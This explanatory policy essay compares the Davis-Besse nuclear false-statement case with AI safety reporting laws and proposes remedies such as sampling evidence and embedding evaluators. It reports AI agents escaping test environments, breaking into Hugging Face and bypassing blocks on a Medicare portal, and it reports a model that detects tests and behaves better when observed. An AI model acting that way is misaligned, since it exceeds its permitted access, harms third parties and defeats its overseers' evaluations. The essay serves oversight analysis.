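Section 1001, the law used against Geisen and Siemaszko, covers false statements on matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction and doesn't depend on any AI statute. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court read "jurisdiction" broadly enough to cover a man's false report to the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped. No law had required him to tell the FBI anything, so a developer's voluntary safety report could also be covered. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the report was material and knowingly false, as they did at Davis-Besse.

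A developer might have to talk to federal agencies for reasons unrelated to AI regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If a developer lied to either agency about such an incident, section 1001 could apply.

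Section 1001 would not normally cover a false summary sent only to California's Office of Emergency Services, because that is a state agency. But SB 53 allows the office to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. If developers reported incidents to a federal agency instead, Section 1001 would cover false statements in those reports.

Silence is harder to prosecute than a lie because courts generally treat it as criminal concealment only if the person had a legal duty to disclose. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in late September 2026 does not create that duty. CBS News described it as a "statement of principles" that voluntarily commits the companies to robust internal controls. Breaking that commitment is not in itself a crime, but knowingly giving a false answer about those controls to a federal official with authority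 over the matter could be.

### Compared with the nuclear rules

The table compares the nuclear rules with the AI statutes on five features. It leaves out section 1001, which applies to people in both industries when they deal with federal agencies.

| Feature | Nuclear rules | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn answers | Yes, when the NRC requests them | No | No | No, but the lead auditor certifies the audit | No |
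| Duty of completeness | Yes, for everything material | No, only a ban on misleading statements | No, only a ban on misleading statements | No, only a ban on misleading statements | Yes, in answers to formal requests |
| Personal liability | The NRC can ban individuals from the industry | None for false reports | None in the reporting rules | None for false reports | None, because fines fall on the provider |
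| Access to underlying evidence | Inspectors at every plant | None in the Act, but the attorney general can issue subpoenas | None in the reporting rules | Auditors have access from 2028 | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| Power to stop operation | The NRC can order a shutdown | None in the Act | None in the reporting rules | None on safety grounds | The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model |

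From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The NRC had all five features, and FirstEnergy still misled it. The sworn letters were no more accurate than the information that reached the vice president, and the agency did not study all the tapes or use its power to order a shutdown. The AI laws would not necessarily work better with the same features. But without access to the evidence, a state official who suspected a false report would have little to check it against.

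### A test that covered 28 tasks, not 65

Suppose a developer uses a test with 69 tasks to check whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer reports that it covered 65 of the tasks and found no dangerous capability, but only 28 of the 65 ran properly. The other 37 crashed or ran without software the model needed, and an automatic summary counted them as completed.

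The difference could leave a real danger undetected. Suppose three of the 69 tasks would have revealed the capability, and the 28 that ran were effectively a random selection. The chance that all three were among the 41 that did not run properly is (41 × 40 × 39) / (69 × 68 × 67), or about one in five. If 65 had run, the chance of missing all three would have been below one in 10,000. The false number is therefore very probably material, which every US false-statement rule described here requires.

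None of the state laws would have required the developer to give the number of tasks. It could have published a short summary saying that it had tested the model and found no dangerous capability. That summary might still be misleading, but it would be harder to challenge than a specific false number. FirstEnergy's first letter likewise became harder to challenge after its drafters removed the percentage of nozzles inspected.

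Once the developer gave the number, its liability in California would depend on who knew about the failed runs. If a manager knew that only 28 tasks had worked, the good-faith exception would not apply. If everyone had trusted the automatic summary, a court would have to decide whether that was reasonable. The court might excuse a rare software fault, but probably not a failure to open any of the test records.

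The attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million for the false statement. If the developer's framework promised a complete test, failing to run one could be a second violation. A $1 million fine is eight times what the NRC fined FirstEnergy for its false letters, but 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

New York and Illinois would treat the false number the same way from January 2027, with a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. In Illinois, the audit covers the section of the Act that bans false statements, so an auditor could compare the published number with the test records. However, the Act does not require the auditor to check every figure or repeat the test.

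In the EU, the result would depend partly on how the Commission received the number. If the Commission had formally asked how many tasks had run properly, an answer of 65 would be incorrect information, and negligence would be enough for a fine. If the developer had only published the number, the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken another part of the Act.

An employee who sent the number to a federal agency knowing it was false could face up to five years in prison. Someone who deliberately avoided finding out whether it was true might also be guilty, but someone who copied the number believing it was true would not be.

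### How anyone would find out

In California, an employee would be the most likely person to reveal the false number. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include the engineer who ran the test. The engineer could go to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints with directors at least quarterly. At FirstEnergy, Goyal's doubts about the first letter did not get beyond the drafting stage. A channel like this could have taken them to the board if he had chosen to use it.

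The protection covers employees, so a contractor like Cook might not qualify. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, employees in California can sue over retaliation. The original RAISE Act also protected employees, but the amended Act has no section with a heading about such protection, so engineers in New York may have to rely on the state's general employment laws.

Outside evaluators could also discover the failed runs by repeating the test, but California doesn't require a developer to use them, only to disclose how much it involved them. The public could question a number in a published report, as outsiders could have questioned FirstEnergy's changing totals in 2001, but not a number that appeared only in a confidential summary of internal risks.

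Any later investigation would need the original test records. Prosecutors could compare FirstEnergy's claims with tapes of its inspections because the plant had kept them. When developers redact material from published documents, SB 53 requires them to keep that material for five years, but the law has no similar rule for raw test results. A developer could delete the logs of the failed tasks without breaking that requirement.

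### Investigations and lawsuits so far

California has taken the most significant action so far, though it concerns a cyberattack rather than a false safety report. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information, at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information.

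On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes the company's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. His office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

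Bonta's suit against OpenAI is the closest case yet to one over a false safety report, because it alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, but does not mention SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies could cost the company far more than a $1 million penalty.

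OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The July attack may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, which would explain why the state might prefer broader laws. Most of the Act's definitions of such an incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would help developers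 detect incidents, but it would not give the state a way to check their reports.

No AI developer is publicly known to have been fined under SB 53 for a false safety report, and New York and Illinois cannot impose such fines until their laws take effect. It is unclear whether the European Commission has sent any AI developer a formal request under Article 91.

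## Does schedule pressure distort AI developers' safety reporting?

According to employees and press reports from 2025 and 2026, pressure to release models on time has affected how AI developers test them. There is less evidence that this pressure has affected what they tell governments, and none of the best-documented cases involves a proven false statement to a regulator.

Shortening tests, disclosing an incident late and making a false statement are different faults, though critics of AI developers often treat them as one. A developer that tests a model for five days and says so has reported honestly, even if the test was poor. The juries convicted Geisen and Siemaszko of making false statements, not of inspecting the reactor head badly.

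### Less time to test

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for later models. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarizes the same report. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

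Developers can do as much testing in fewer days if they automate many tests and run them at the same time. But some researchers at OpenAI also said that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and automation doesn't explain that as well.

A clearer link between the schedule and a safety decision emerged in autumn 2026. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* story, describes emails in which two employees warned OpenAI executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. They sent the emails some months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra precautions followed. OpenAI spokesperson Drew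 Pusateri said the company took any security concern seriously and had since slowed some of its development.

The *Times* had seen messages between the employees and executives. Nobody has published a comparable message from Davis-Besse, and the link there between the schedule and what engineers wrote is an inference. However, the OpenAI exchange was about how the company ran its tests, not what it told outsiders.

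David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI model launches before he resigned, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He criticized a culture of trial and error but did not accuse OpenAI of false reporting. OpenAI answered that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

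On 24 November Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between the models' power and people's control over them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that some feared their leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". The sources' fears are about what executives may do, so they are weaker evidence than the emails.

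### Late disclosure

Some safety reports have come out after the product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short account of the model's safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said it had not published the card at launch because the release was experimental. But people were already using the model, so the card came too late to inform their decision to start.

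The most serious documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent bypassed blocks on a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI told Information Age that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

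On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
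| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a figure one day higher, apparently because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

For most of the first 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach. It found the incident in a review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. The 29 days it then took to report the breach are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day. Australia's prime minister,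 Anthony Albanese, called both the delay and the method unacceptable. He said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incident reports. The Medicare breach was not among them. The framework puts incidents that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Security is a fair reason to delay telling the public about a weakness that someone could still exploit, but not to delay telling the portal's owner.

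Australian officials were also slow, taking nine days to tell the prime minister's office, and one of them planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Ministers complained about when and how OpenAI had told them, not about the accuracy of its email. There is also no evidence that OpenAI delayed the notice to protect a release date. Slow investigation or poor procedures could explain the delay equally well.

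*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers tell the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Under that rule, Australia would have heard by about 13 August. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when the fault was in OpenAI's monitoring. But it would remove a developer's freedom to decide when an incident is important enough to report, which FirstEnergy had when it kept the Exponent report from the NRC in the winter of 2006–07.

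### False statements

California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company misled the public, not that it lied to a regulator.

The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that developers' reports are accurate. Investigators checked FirstEnergy's numbers only after workers found the hole, and outsiders have seldom been able to check an AI developer's reports in this way. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that many laboratories disclose too little about their tests and safeguards for anyone to verify their safety claims.

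A report can also be false without anyone lying. According to *The New York Times*, OpenAI found in a review that its models had gained unauthorised internet access that nobody noticed at the time. If an employee had told a regulator before the review that the models had stayed inside their test environments, the employee would have been honestly mistaken.

A harder case is a developer that writes one document for the regulator and another for itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He takes this as proof that the company will submit one version for the law and keep a different one "for real". Having two documents isn't deceptive if both are accurate and public, but a company may hold itself to the weaker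 one, so regulators have reason to ask which document its staff follow.

### Pauses and volunteered incidents

The best evidence that schedules do not always override safety concerns comes from September 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after new safeguards failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet. Although giving up a finished product is expensive, the company said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns.

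Developers have also reported incidents that outsiders might never have found. Services Australia had apparently not noticed the Medicare breach in almost three months, so OpenAI could probably have kept quiet. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems.

These are real counterexamples, with two qualifications. OpenAI slowed down only after the attack on Hugging Face drew worldwide attention, so its behaviour that autumn may not show what it would do with nobody watching. A company can also compromise on its schedule while misreporting its evidence. At a meeting on 28 November 2001, FirstEnergy offered to shut Davis-Besse six weeks early, and Geisen repeated the false claim about the 1996 inspection.

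### How far does the comparison hold?

Writers on AI have borrowed ideas from nuclear power, though apparently none has discussed Davis-Besse by name. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, want developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear liability rules to propose fuller safety documentation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on existing incident reporting by nuclear operators, airlines and hospitals.

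Davis-Besse is a warning about all of these proposals. FirstEnergy's letter of 17 October 2001 was in effect a safety case. Its argument about crack growth was clear but relied on the 1996 inspection, and the format did not reveal that this inspection had been incomplete.

Other writers have used better-known accidents to make a political point. Pike (2025), in *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster*, asks what kind of failure might force governments to regulate AI, and suggests a cascade like the one at Three Mile Island. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that neglecting safety could hold AI back, just as the collapse in public support after that accident held back nuclear power. This risk gives the industry a reason to be careful, but a weaker one for any single company, which would keep the profit from a rushed release and share the damage to public trust with its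 competitors.

Robinson compares the two industries most directly. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he asks for the kind of redundancy found in airports and nuclear plants, where one tired mechanic who ticks the wrong box cannot cause a disaster. Davis-Besse is an awkward example for him because the people in each of its several layers of checking relied on the layer below, and the layers failed together.

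Applying nuclear methods to AI also has a drawback. *Book Review*, an essay on a history of nuclear risk assessment, quotes David Okrent, a former member of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, warning that a wasteful approach to safety leads to deaths. The same would apply to AI if long reviews delayed useful systems without making them safer.

The commercial pressures also differ, and are probably more persistent for AI developers. Plant staff could estimate the cost of an early shutdown, and the pressure to avoid one would have ended with the planned outage in March 2002. A developer that holds back a model cannot know how much business it will lose or when its competitors will stop, and it faces the same problem at the next launch. But FirstEnergy needed to persuade the NRC not to order a shutdown. American developers generally need no regulator's permission to release a model,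 so they have less to gain from lying to one.

Testing a model is also harder than inspecting steel. Developers keep changing their models, so a test result may not apply to the version people use. Unlike steel, some models can also tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly showed this awareness in about 13 per cent of test conversations, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, it misbehaved more often in some cases, though it still behaved at least as well overall as earlier Claude models. Anthropic could not rule out that the awareness partly explained the low rates of deception in its tests.

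Models are easier to re-examine in one respect, though, because a developer can store an exact copy and repeat a test on it years later. Nobody could go back to the reactor head as it had been in 1996, which is why the tapes mattered so much.

The lack of settled standards is a more serious obstacle. Holmberg could count how many of the nozzles on a tape met the NRC's standard, but AI evaluators have no agreed list of what a test must cover or what result is good enough. A developer can write that it tested a model "thoroughly," and no one can prove the claim false. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extreme risks from AI, recommends the methods of industrial risk assessment, which work best with a record of past failures. GAO's consultants could estimate the leaks at Davis-Besse from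 those at similar plants, but AI developers have no comparable record for the worst outcomes.

### Which remedies would have exposed the 2001 claims?

The simplest remedy is to give the regulator the original evidence instead of a summary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded the weakness of summaries, saying that although his company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

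At Davis-Besse this remedy would very probably have worked, and without much labour. FirstEnergy claimed that staff had seen 65 nozzles in 1996, but at most 51 of those were visible on the tape. Suppose an inspector with the full tape and a map of the head had picked ten of the 65 at random and looked for them. The chance that all ten would have been visible is

(51 × 50 × … × 42) / (65 × 64 × … × 56) ≈ 0.07

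so the inspector would have had at least a 93 per cent chance of finding a nozzle that the tape did not show. Even five nozzles would have given a 72 per cent chance. Sampling matters even more for AI, since nobody can read billions of test runs. But the regulator has to choose the sample. On 8 November 2001 Geisen held the remote control.

A second possibility is to require whoever signs a report to check the source personally. Campbell's oath had rested on his employees' signatures. The 1996 inspection lasted an hour, so a signatory could have watched the whole recording in a morning. This would have caught an honest mistake and made it much harder for the signatory to plead ignorance. It would not have stopped someone prepared to lie, and Siemaszko had studied the tapes. At an AI company one person could not check everything, so different people would have to sign for different tests.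 A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they could never tell what the company had promised on safety or whether anyone had done it, and having named people sign for each test would help with that too.

A stopping rule fixed in advance could have made the false claims less useful, though it would not have exposed them. The NRC could not justify its December deadline on technical grounds, which left room to bargain. If it had decided beforehand that a high-risk plant must shut down unless every nozzle had passed a qualified examination by a certain date, a claim that staff had "viewed" 65 of them would not have been enough. FirstEnergy might then have made a bolder false claim, so someone still has to check the evidence under such a rule.

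Another weakness of developers' own stopping rules is that the developer can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions make it less likely that OpenAI would weaken its requirements secretly, but OpenAI could still loosen them in response to another company's decision, when the pressure to release is greatest.

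Goyal knew that the 1996 inspection was incomplete, and protected dissent might have exposed the claims if he had used it. Protection would have made it less risky for him to speak to the NRC, but would not have guaranteed that he did. At OpenAI, the two employees who warned about monitoring reached senior executives, who put the release schedule first. This suggests that access to executives is not enough, and that dissenters need someone to turn to who does not depend on the schedule.

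Outside evaluators working inside the company could be those people. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading developer give such a team lasting access like an employee's, so that it could verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside bank staff. In November, he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the wider plan to slow AI development, calling Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and pointing to the civil and criminal liability companies already face, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. FirstEnergy was also subject to liability, but it took effect only after the hole had appeared.

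Anthropic has begun to carry out the proposal. By 15 October it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

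Critics doubt this is enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Zvi thinks the labs have already fallen short of their promise of employee-like access because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, as FirstEnergy chose the assessors who reviewed Davis-Besse after 2004.

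Putting an evaluator on site achieves little by itself. The NRC's resident inspectors could read the condition reports but did not recognise rust-coloured acid as a sign of corrosion. An evaluator would have needed the specific job of comparing each claim in the letters with its source. The right to interview staff in private, which METR has asked for, would also have helped. If an evaluator had asked Goyal in October 2001 how much of the head he saw in 1996, and Goyal had answered as he later testified, the evaluator could have learned the truth in a few minutes.
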